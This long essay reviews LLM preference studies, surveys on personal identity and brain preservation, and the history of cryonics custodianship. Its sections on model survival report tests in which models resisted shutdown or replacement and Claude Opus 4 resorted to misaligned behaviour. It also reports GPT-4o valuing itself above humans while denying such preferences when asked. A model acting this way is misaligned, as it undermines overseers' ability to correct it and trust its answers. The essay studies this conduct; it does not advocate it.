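The best-known test comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. They described the two options as observations about the state of the world, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the models to answer only A or B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

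They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. They assume that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. If some set of values for μ and σ fits the answers well, the model's choices are consistent with one another. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

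To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. They don't give the fitted values of *a* and *b*, so the ones here are invented. Suppose *a* is 0.4 for both American and Japanese lives, while *b* is 0.20 for American lives and 1.12 for Japanese ones. One Japanese life then has a utility of 1.12, because ln 1 = 0. The number of American lives with the same utility satisfies

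0.4 ln *N* + 0.20 = 1.12,

so ln *N* = 0.92 ÷ 0.4 = 2.3, and *N* is about 10. That is roughly the rate Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. If σ is 0.5 for both outcomes, a model with these utilities would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 90% of the time.

The researchers compared individuals in the same way, using years of healthy life. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. They note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

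Because the curve is logarithmic, a small change in *b* can change these rates a lot. Raising *b* for American lives from 0.20 to 0.48, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3, would cut the rate from ten to five. The curve also implies that saving eight billion people instead of four billion adds the same utility as saving two people instead of one. Nobody has tested whether the curve holds for such large numbers, but an AI that valued lives this way would have little reason to save all of humanity rather than half.

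### Order, wording and context

When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A indicates indifference. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit the models' other choices much better.

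This explanation works well for the car, but a model may also be undecided in a way that averaging can't detect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depends, between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model. A model that would have said "it depends" about two groups of patients might pick the same group in both orders if forced to choose, and the fit would record a firm preference. Sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a model has no values, though. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that order and wording shift people's moral judgements too, and that it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in models.

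It is also unclear what the model is ranking, because the question Mazeika and colleagues asked is, taken literally, about two pieces of news. Suppose one option is that doctors saved a man in Haiti from cholera, and the other is that they saved a man in Ohio from it. Cholera is very rare in Ohio, so the second option also suggests an outbreak. Someone who valued both men equally could therefore prefer the first, and the fit would then give the American's life a lower value. A clearer question would say that the model can save only one of the men and that everything else stays the same.

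Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of the experiment on five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mazeika and colleagues had found that rankings barely changed when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation, or put unrelated software logs in front of them. Trhlik and colleagues instead had the models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task.

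The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes about human life and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

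Trhlik and colleagues calculate exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the invented example, dividing the utility of the Japanese life by 2.47 would cut the rate from ten American lives to about two. So anyone who claims that a model values one nationality ten times as much as another needs to say what the model was doing at the time. The evidence is much stronger for the broad ranking of saving a life above receiving money.

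Two other studies suggest that models' priorities are least like people's, and least uniform, in the cases most relevant to this question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models agreed with people when one patient had the clearly stronger claim to a transplant, but often went against the human majority when the claims conflicted. For instance, many did not count a patient's dependent children as making up for a record of serious crime. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reports that ten models prioritized values differently depending on whether a choice affected a human or another AI.

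### Answers and actions

A model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does. For *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers worked out which outcomes each of seven models ranked high and low. They then gave the models essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations to write, and told them that success would bring about either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome a model had been told about found no reliable difference in quality. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models named their highest-ranked outcome over 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, but this result covers only the models' answers to questions.

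*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing what models do. Nine models controlled simulated farm vehicles and had to decide whether to run over animals or use extra fuel to avoid them. All of them steered round rocks, so they understood the controls and the costs. When the prompt no longer mentioned any expectation of moral behaviour, they almost always ran the animals over. They also hit wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were protecting property more than showing compassion. The test doesn't involve people, and models may have had far more training against harming people than against harming animals. Still, the results are a reason not to infer what a model would do with real machinery from its stated preferences.

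### What models say about their own survival

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of what it is affects what it will accept. They trained several versions of each of five existing models, using 1,200 short dialogues per version. The dialogues taught each version what "I" refers to and when that thing ends, but contained no preferences or value judgements. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training and uses to run. Another learned that it was the process now running. Hao and Ho then proposed shutting the model down, deleting its weights, and giving its work to a substitute.

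| What the model learned that it is | When it ends, on that definition | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no extra training) | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | When no copy of the weights exists anywhere | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its preferences | When nothing has those preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
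| The running process | When the process stops, even if someone replays it | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The version that identifies with its weights resembles Moravec's remark that people are not dead until the last copy of them is erased. The version that identifies with a process is closer to the biological view, since it treats even a perfect replay as someone else. Teaching a model one of these definitions was alone enough to change whether it would accept being shut down. This supports the idea that an AI's view of survival could affect what it does, but the evidence covers only the AI's own survival and comes from hypothetical choices, with one training run per version.

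Models without this special training don't seem to think of themselves as patterns that would continue in a copy. They rarely called a copy "me", and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. But models can still object to being replaced. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to misaligned behaviour when the test left it no ethical option.

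### Retired models kept as files

Partly because of such tests, Anthropic promised on 4 November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and any it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its other reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and keeps the transcripts, but it doesn't promise to act on their requests. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation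 commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

A retired AI model that nobody runs is a real example of a mind-like system that exists only as data. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas preserving their weights is a low-cost step. It therefore stores retired models instead of running them, much as some forecasts have AI storing humans as data because that costs less than keeping them alive. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but it gives no date. Whether the models run again depends on whoever holds the weights, as it would for a person stored as a file.

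The comparison with humans is limited because a model's weights are already a file, so storing them requires no scan and destroys nothing. Engineers can check that a copy matches the original bit for bit and load it onto suitable hardware to get the same model back, which nobody can yet do with a human. But the weights don't contain the conversations the model was having when it was retired. If Ada were stored the same way, she might wake up with her character but without her memories of the last forty years.

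### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies gives a model a choice between a living human and a stored one. A sample prompt in *Utility Engineering* comes close, offering a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. But Mazeika and colleagues use it to show how their prompts are worded and don't report a separate result for it.

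A direct test could use five outcomes for the same group of people:

1. They go on living in their own bodies.
2. A scan destroys their bodies, and engineers run the uploads at once.
3. A scan destroys their bodies, and engineers run the uploads after a hundred years.
4. A scan destroys their bodies, and nobody ever runs the files.
5. They die, and nothing remains from which to rebuild them.

Describing each outcome for groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people would give 20 descriptions and 190 pairs. Asking about each pair ten times in each order, in each of five contexts, would take 19,000 answers per model, far fewer than the 122,500 that Trhlik and colleagues collected. The answers would show how many stored people a model treats as worth one living person. A large gap between the third and fourth outcomes would suggest that the model's preferences depend, as Parfit's did, on whether anyone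 eventually wakes up. The descriptions should avoid words such as "killed" and "saved", which would suggest which answer is expected, and half of them should say that the people had agreed to the scan.

Researchers should ask separately whether the people in each case have died, because a model might say that a stored person is alive and still prefer to leave her in her body. They should also test how the model acts, which they could do by having it run a simulated hospital with orders never to let a patient be lost, where scanning a patient costs a hundredth as much as treatment. Repeating this with Hao and Ho's specially trained versions would show whether a model that identifies with its own weights is quicker to scan patients instead of treating them.

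### From questionnaires to a superintelligence

Such answers could bear only weakly on forecasts that rely on an AI caring at least slightly about human survival, because they reflect current training and a little more training can change them. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, probably because the models learn from much the same text. If that trend continued, a superintelligence trained on the same text might start out with similar values, though it could revise them.

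The broad preference for saving lives is the most stable result so far, but it doesn't show whether an AI would choose Ada over her file if it thought the file was Ada. A superintelligence would probably recognise a questionnaire and could give whatever answers suited it. Developers would have good reason to worry if their model chose the OpenAI weights over the sick child in every context, but a model that always chose the child might value the child or might only have learned which answer people expect.

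## Surveys and experiments on what people count as survival

It is easier to find out whether people would accept Ada's file as Ada than whether an AI would, because researchers can ask people and have less reason to suspect a strategic answer. Researchers have asked philosophers whether an upload would be the same person as the one scanned, neuroscientists how likely a well-preserved brain is to still hold its memories, and doctors how likely it is that enough of a patient would remain to revive them. These are three different questions, although people often quote the percentages as if each were the chance of surviving.

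### Philosophers on uploading

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. A little under a quarter of those invited took part. The questions are very short. The one on uploading reads, in full, "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

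| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| Brain replaced by a digital emulation | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

Parfit's wide criterion accepts any reliable cause, so both travellers could survive under it. But the teletransporter produces a living human being, whereas an upload would have to be conscious while running on a computer. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% were against it. Doubts about machine consciousness may therefore explain much of the difference between the two rows.

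Philosophers' general theories of personal identity predict their answers on uploading less well than one might expect. About 44% favoured a psychological view and 19% a biological one, while 27% said that people survive uploading. If the groups who answered the two questions were similar, at least a third of those with a psychological view did not say that people survive uploading. Holding a psychological view without accepting survival is consistent, because Parfit's narrow version of the psychological criterion requires the person's own brain to continue.

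The wording also leaves open whether engineers replace the brain gradually or all at once, which matters to Weber and Chalmers. Neither question covers a file that nobody runs. It would be odd to think that Ada survives as an unused file but not as a running emulation made from it, so the share of philosophers who would count storage alone as survival is probably below 27%.

A vote can't settle whether Ada survives, and philosophers have no test for it. But the results do show that experts have not settled on the pattern view, so an AI that destroyed eight billion brains because it considered that view established would be mistaken about expert opinion.

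### Originals and perfect copies

In *Children Prefer Certain Individuals Over Perfect Duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to persuade young children that a machine could copy objects exactly. Children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to, such as a toy they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. In a second experiment, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object.

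The children seem to have cared about an object's history as well as its qualities, much as Cohen thought adults reasonably do. That supports the idea that people value particular things. The finding is weaker evidence about uploading, because a blanket has no memories that a copy could continue, and a child who refuses the copy isn't denying that the blanket survived.

In *Do Children Think That Duplicating the Body Also Duplicates the Mind?* (2012), Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Bloom made the machine appear to copy a live hamster, which is closer to the case of a person. Five- and six-year-olds thought that more of the hamster's physical properties than its memories had carried over to the copy, and that even fewer memories had carried over if the first hamster had a name. The children may have felt that memories belong to one individual, or just doubted that the machine could copy something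 invisible. Adults who reject uploading could likewise be imagining a bad copy, even when researchers tell them it is perfect.

### Which traits people treat as essential

*The Essential Moral Self* (Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments in which people judged how much changes in various mental and physical traits would affect who someone was. Moral traits mattered most. Memories, particularly emotional and autobiographical ones, also mattered a good deal, while perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits.

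In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols studied real patients instead of imaginary cases, asking family members how much the patient still seemed to be the same person. Frontotemporal dementia, which often changes moral behaviour, had the largest effect on perceived identity, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, had the smallest. After they controlled for moral change, memory loss had no measurable effect.

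If Ada's husband judged as these relatives did, he would more readily accept a reconstruction that was as kind as Ada but had forgotten her childhood than one that remembered everything but had become cruel. Research on brain preservation uses long-term memory as its main test, so it could miss the changes that families notice most.

But "she isn't the same person any more" usually means that someone has changed a great deal. For this reason, Christina Starmans and Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that such experiments measure similarity, not whether someone still exists. A man who says his wife is no longer the woman he married doesn't think that she has died or lost her claim to the house. The findings are therefore a better guide to what people want a reconstruction to get right than to when they think a person has died.

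One way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask people who should get the money. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Self Is* (2020), Jan Woike, Philip Collard and Hood asked 1,525 participants to imagine an accident that split one person into two, who differed in how much each kept of the original's memories, psychology, body, social ties and possessions. Participants divided compensation between the two or ruled on an inheritance, and also said which was the original person.

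Most participants relied on memory and personality, and gave some weight to the body and relationships. This counts in favour of the pattern view, although the experimenters had based their method on Nozick's closest-continuer theory. Many participants also said that both people were the original, which neither Nozick's theory nor the transitivity of identity allows. Such participants might well say that both of Ada's copies are Ada and should share the house.

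### What people think of uploading

Research on public reactions to uploading has mostly measured approval. In *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who knew and enjoyed science fiction were more favourable to uploading. People who scored high on sexual disgust, or who cared strongly about purity, were more likely to condemn it. A follow-up, *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), linked approval to Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends.

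These findings don't show whether participants thought a person survives being uploaded. Someone could believe that Ada lives on in the computer and still find the procedure revolting, or believe that it kills her and still defend her right to choose it. The studies would help an AI predict who would resist being scanned, but it would have to ask a different question to learn how many people would regard the scan as their death.

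### Whether the information is there

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed neuroscientists about information and deliberately left out identity. Between August and October 2024, they collected answers from 312 people in two groups. One group had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and the other had contributed to recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

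| Group | Working addresses | Responses | Response rate | Finished every required question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram experts | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | 25 |
| COSYNE neuroscientists | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | 205 |

Such low response rates would be a serious problem if enthusiasts for brain preservation had been the most eager to reply. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which reduced that risk.

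In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes the brain before cooling it, would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median estimate was 41%, but few respondents seem to have chosen a figure close to that, since the answers clustered near 10% and near 75%. Respondents' own estimates also correlated strongly (0.76) with their guesses about what others would say, which suggests that many people in both clusters thought their colleagues agreed with them.

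The engram experts had a lower median than the COSYNE group, 30% against 50%. With so few experts, the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. But it doesn't support the idea that the people who study memory most closely are the most optimistic.

About 70% of the neuroscientists accepted that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But only 46% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a complete static snapshot of a brain, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else someone might need to read the memory, 47% chose recordings of changing brain activity. Ada's file would contain no such recordings unless the AI had made them before it scanned her.

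Respondents also estimated the chance that someone could build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40% if the builders had a structural map of that animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. An AI that controlled living people and cared about accuracy would therefore have a reason to record their brain activity before preserving them.

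The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. For a human emulation, the median dates were 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance. These dates are imprecise because respondents chose from a list that went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. Respondents also weren't asked to suppose that a superintelligence was doing the research.

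Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to disregard the moral and philosophical consequences. They did not ask whether the emulation would be conscious or would continue the original person, as Zeleznikow-Johnston notes in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* A forum post about the results is titled *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial*, but for many people, whether preservation "works" depends on those two questions, which the neuroscientists did not judge.

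### Whether anyone could revive the patient

The same three researchers surveyed American doctors in October 2025. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports on 334 members of Sermo, an online platform for verified doctors, of whom 150 worked in primary care and 184 in other specialties. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because the number who saw the invitation is unknown. Of the 598 who responded, 208 belonged to specialties that had already filled their quotas, and the researchers excluded another 41 who tried to submit the survey in under three minutes. Unlike the neuroscientists, the doctors could see from the title that the survey was about preservation after death, so those interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

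The doctors read about an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses and the positions of key molecules. They estimated the probability that the brain still held much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, so that future technology, however distant, might make revival possible. The median estimate was 25.5%. The question combined whether the information survived with whether it could ever be used for revival, so a doctor who answered 10% might have thought that the information was lost, or that it was all there but nobody would ever be able to use it.

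In a separate question, doctors rated how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival. Of those doctors, 27.9% called it somewhat or very plausible, and about 47% called it somewhat or very implausible. The 25.5% figure is a probability, not a share of doctors.

Two news reports, Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* and Kirkey's *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body* (2026), give the median for neurosurgeons as 72%. But in the paper itself, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues write that the medians were consistent across specialties, at roughly 20–30%, and that the groups were too small for meaningful comparison. In his own account, Zeleznikow-Johnston calls the neurosurgeons only "slightly more optimistic". Both news reports quote the same press statement, so they may not be independent,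 and the 72% figure should be disregarded unless the underlying data confirm it.

More doctors were willing to help with preservation than thought revival plausible. About 71% would allow a colleague to prescribe an anticoagulant to a dying patient solely to improve preservation, and 58% thought discussing preservation and helping a patient get it could be part of compassionate care. For a patient who had chosen an assisted death, 44% would let the procedure begin after the patient lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, while 29% opposed this. A doctor can support any of these out of respect for the patient's wishes without expecting revival.

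Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the 25.5% with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They acknowledge that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. The 22% comes from counting patients, whereas the 25.5% summarises guesses about something nobody has ever done. In a 2023 comment quoted by Kirkey, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan called success "next to impossible" because dying and freezing damage the brain. He was objecting to preservation as it usually happens, while the doctors had to assume that this patient's brain was intact.

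The doctors left 1,487 comments, and only 23 mentioned consciousness or personal identity. An AI model sorted the comments, so the count is approximate. The doctors weren't asked whether a revived patient would be the same person, so the low count doesn't show that the others thought so.

All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. According to Gizmodo, Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation, McKenzie works for the non-profit Sparks Brain Preservation, and Kendziorra runs the preservation company Tomorrow Bio and owns shares in it. Kirkey reports that CryoDAO, which funds research on cryopreservation, paid the doctors' fees. Zeleznikow-Johnston says he wants preservation to work and had hoped for results like these. He and his co-authors have published the questions and raw answers, and he has invited sceptics to repeat the survey. A fairly low median doesn't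 rule out bias, because nobody knows what a neutral team would have found.

Their commitments are clearest in the physician paper's introduction, which attributes to neuroscience the understanding that "personal identity depends primarily on structural brain preservation". One of the two works it cites for this is the experiment by Woike, Collard and Hood, which measured how people judged imaginary accidents. Neuroscience can show that memory depends on structure, but animalists accept this and still deny that the structure is the person.

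### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the neuroscientists' 41%, the doctors' 25.5% and the philosophers' 27% gives about 3%, which is not a useful estimate of Ada's chances.

The calculation counts the same doubt twice, because the doctors had already allowed for the possibility that the information was gone. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a brain's structure holds everything that matters and, if it does, a 60% chance that someone eventually learns to revive people from it. The chance of revival is then 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. Multiplying by 40% again would wrongly reduce it to 9.6%.

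McKenzie makes a related point in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* He lists six things that would all have to go right for a preserved person:

1. The ideal procedure keeps enough information for survival.
2. The actual procedure comes close enough to the ideal.
3. The brain stays preserved.
4. Civilisation lasts long enough.
5. Someone develops a way to revive people.
6. Someone uses it on this particular person.

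He warns against multiplying these as if they were independent, because most of them depend on the first. If the ideal procedure keeps the information, evidence for it should accumulate and attract money, better organisations and more research on revival. If it doesn't, neuroscientists will probably find out, and the field will shrink. McKenzie considers the second step the weakest in practice, because people die alone or far from help. An AI that controlled the timing could avoid most of that problem, but Ada would depend entirely on the AI for the sixth step.

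Even his first step assumes something about identity, because how much information is "enough for survival" depends on what survival is. Better preservation would not address every objection to cryonics. One commenter on the essay pointed out that some people who say cryonics doesn't work mean that a person is lost when brain activity stops, and that anyone revived later would be somebody else with the same memories.

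The 27% is the share of philosophers who lean towards survival, not the probability that people survive uploading. If every philosopher were 51% confident that uploading kills people, that share would be zero, even though each of them would give survival a 49% chance. No later observation would show which side was right either, since both sides would expect an upload of Ada to wake up and say that she was Ada.

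Medians from different questions can't simply be multiplied, even when all are probabilities. If three experts each estimate the chance that the information is there, and then the chance of revival if it is, the product of the two medians may not equal the median of the three experts' overall chances of revival.

| Expert | Information is there | Revival, if it is | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 9% |
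| Second | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Third | 75% | 40% | 30% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 16%, but the median of the experts' own combined estimates is 9%. The neuroscientists' opinions were divided enough that multiplying medians could produce large errors.

In her wager about uploading, Ada multiplied an 80% chance that uploads are conscious by a 75% chance that animalism is false. She could multiply them because both numbers were her own estimates and she treated the two questions as independent. To judge her chance of surviving through a stored record, she would need her own estimates of how likely it is that the file holds enough information, that someone would run it successfully if it did, and that the woman who then woke up would be her. No one in these surveys was asked all three questions.

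## Preservation in practice and the ethics of keeping people in storage

Ada's chance of waking up depends partly on whoever looks after her record until then. Cryonics organisations have looked after preserved people for about sixty years, but none has revived anyone. According to the Russian news site Vesti, the science director of the cryonics company KrioRus put the world total at 740 people in October 2026, including 566 in the United States and 109 in Russia. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 740 every six minutes.

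Two American non-profits hold most of the people preserved so far. Alcor, in Arizona, had 250 "patients" and about 1,600 members in March 2026, according to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026). Members pay at least $100 a month, plus roughly $220,000 to preserve the whole body or $80,000 for the head, and many cover this with life insurance. CryoComparisons, an anonymous website, lists 268 patients at the Cryonics Institute in Michigan and 20 for Tomorrow Bio, a Berlin company that leaves storage to a non-profit foundation. Customers get no guarantee of revival (Fortune, 2024).

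The paperwork treats these people as dead. Alcor's *FAQ* explains that a member signs a cryopreservation agreement, a consent form, and a testamentary document that donates her remains to Alcor. Two witnesses from outside the family must also sign. After Ada's legal death, Alcor would hold her as a donated body. If it broke the agreement, someone else would have to complain on her behalf.

### The people who thawed

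Most of the first people frozen did not stay frozen. Perry (1992), in a history for Alcor's magazine that he last updated in 2014, counts seventeen documented freezings through 1973, sixteen of which failed. The exception is James Bedford, who has been in cold storage since January 1967. His son kept him in several places for about two decades before handing him over to Alcor.

The best-known failure happened at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, in a cemetery vault run by Robert Nelson of the Cryonics Society of California. In 1969 Nelson had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary and a fourth in a capsule of liquid nitrogen. He and the mortician opened the capsule, packed all four people inside, and had a welder reseal it. The capsule went into the vault in May 1970. The relatives had stopped paying, and Perry concludes that Nelson quietly let the four thaw by about the end of 1971. A second capsule,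 with three people inside, ran out of nitrogen around 1974, apparently because nobody had checked it often enough. Nelson gave up on the last two, a man and a six-year-old boy, in 1979. *A History of Cryonics* reports that he had taken most of the nine as charity cases or on a pay-as-you-go basis.

Some of the relatives sued. Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* reports that the families of three of the dead had paid $31,294. According to Perry, the court found Nelson liable for fraud, found both him and the mortician liable for intentionally causing emotional distress, and set damages at nearly a million dollars. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000, and Nelson paid only his lawyers. The case was about the relatives' money and distress, and nobody was compensated for any chance of revival that the people in the vault may have lost.

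Some preservations failed for reasons other than money. In New Jersey, a policeman, Nicholas DeBlasio, kept his wife and another woman frozen in a vault he tended himself. He checked the capsule only every seven weeks, by which time it would have been nearly out of coolant. In 1978, someone breaking ice off the lid with a hammer or other heavy object caused a leak in the vacuum insulation. More failures followed, and in 1980 he gave up and the two women were buried.

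Failures have been much rarer since then. Perry thinks the early ones happened partly because the relatives who paid for storage had not signed up themselves, and he recommends that only people who have arranged their own preservation should look after others. Alcor does something like this. Observer reports that every board member and executive is enrolled. An AI custodian would presumably not expect to be stored this way itself, so it would lack this incentive to keep others preserved.

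### What a stored person depends on

A stored person needs a custodian, physical conditions that prevent decay, and someone able and willing to revive her. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (2026) explains that Alcor's large tanks are insulated and use no electricity, and that staff only have to replace the liquid nitrogen that evaporates. A blackout would not immediately harm the people stored there, but a long interruption in nitrogen deliveries would.

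Chemical fixation makes storage less dependent on deliveries of coolant. Human brain tissue kept in formalin at room temperature for 50 years took a silver stain about as well as tissue kept that way for five years. The stain shows only a few per cent of the cells, so the result is weak evidence about the condition of a whole brain. A digital file needs no cooling, but somebody has to keep moving it to new hardware before the old hardware fails.

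The custodian also needs an income. Alcor puts a significant part of each patient's funding into trusts meant to pay for storage and build up capital for eventual revival. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* puts the trust for patients' care at $17,322,440 in 2022, when Alcor had 248 patients, or about $69,800 each. The capital needed to care for a patient indefinitely is her yearly cost divided by the rate of return after inflation. At a return of 2%, $69,800 would pay for about $1,400 of care a year, and at 1%, about $700. Any money for reviving her would be additional.

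Revival is not currently possible at any price. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Observer that he could count on one hand the neuroscientists who take cryonics seriously. The neuroscientists' median of 41% suggests that more of them are open to the basic idea, although that figure was for a brain better preserved than Alcor's usually are.

Alcor's emphasis also seems to have changed. Its magazine, *Cryonics* (2018), called reviving patients "fundamental to its mission". In 2026 its chief executive, James Arrowood, told Observer that some people hope for revival, "but that's the lottery ticket", and said his goal for his lifetime was longer storage for donated organs. An organisation could keep people in storage for a century while gradually losing interest in whether they were ever revived.

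### Whether consent turns killing into rescue

Donnelly (2018), in *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades*, reported on a startup whose preservation process would kill the client. Such a process would have the same chemical effects on Ada whether or not she consented, and neither the pattern view nor animalism makes her survival depend on consent. But her consent can determine whether the person who preserves her wrongs her.

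Surgery is similar. Cutting open someone's chest without consent is normally assault, and even with consent it is treatment only if the operation might help. A surgeon who removed a healthy heart at the patient's request would not be rescuing him. Preservation counts as rescue only if it offers Ada better prospects than she would otherwise have, and if she agrees to it or there is good reason to think she would.

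Kim Suozzi's case meets both conditions if revival is possible. At 23, dying of a brain tumour, she raised the money online for Alcor to preserve her head (BioEdge, *Seeking eternal life in a freezer*, 2026). Alcor preserves people only after legal death, so she gave up almost nothing, and even a very small chance of revival could have made it worthwhile. A healthy 23-year-old who chose to be preserved immediately would give up perhaps sixty years of life for the same chance.

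Preservation works better if it starts before the heart stops, which gives the people doing it a motive to hasten death. In the 1980s, Alcor was accused of hastening the death of Dora Kent, whom it had preserved. Alcor denied giving her barbiturates before her legal death and said its staff had worked hard to keep her alive until they were ready. Legal death currently separates preserving a body from killing a patient, though many of the doctors surveyed in 2025 would allow preservation to start earlier in an assisted death.

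Consent is also limited by what a person can foresee. Someone who signed up in 1990 may have agreed to wake in a repaired body, but she probably hadn't thought about whether an AI could run forty copies of her.

### When a custodian should revive someone

If Ada agreed to storage so that she could wake up, a custodian who can wake her but never does has broken the agreement. A hospital would do the same if it kept a patient under anaesthetic after an operation because sleeping patients are easier to manage. This is a good argument for a duty to revive her, but the duty depends on the custodian's resources. Alcor had revenue of $4 million in 2024, and might be unable to afford reviving 250 people even if somebody invented a way to do it. An AI that controlled the resources of the solar system would not have this limitation.

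Ada's own interests might favour waiting. Suppose revival would work with probability *p* this year and *p′* next year, and the probability of losing her record during the year is *h*. Waiting a year improves her chances only if *p′*(1 − *h*) > *p*. If the method has a 60% chance of working now and a 66% chance next year, and the risk of loss is 1%, waiting raises her chance of revival to 0.66 × 0.99, or about 65%. Once the method works 95% of the time and will improve only to 95.5% the next year, waiting at the same risk of loss would lower her chance to about 94.5%, so the custodian should revive her.

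This rule is based only on whether Ada wakes up. She might accept worse odds to wake while her daughter was alive, and she could say so in advance. A custodian could also abuse the rule, because if it always expected a much better method next year, it would never revive anybody. Ada would be safer with an agreement that required the custodian to revive her once the success rate reached a stated level, and that had someone else measure the rate.

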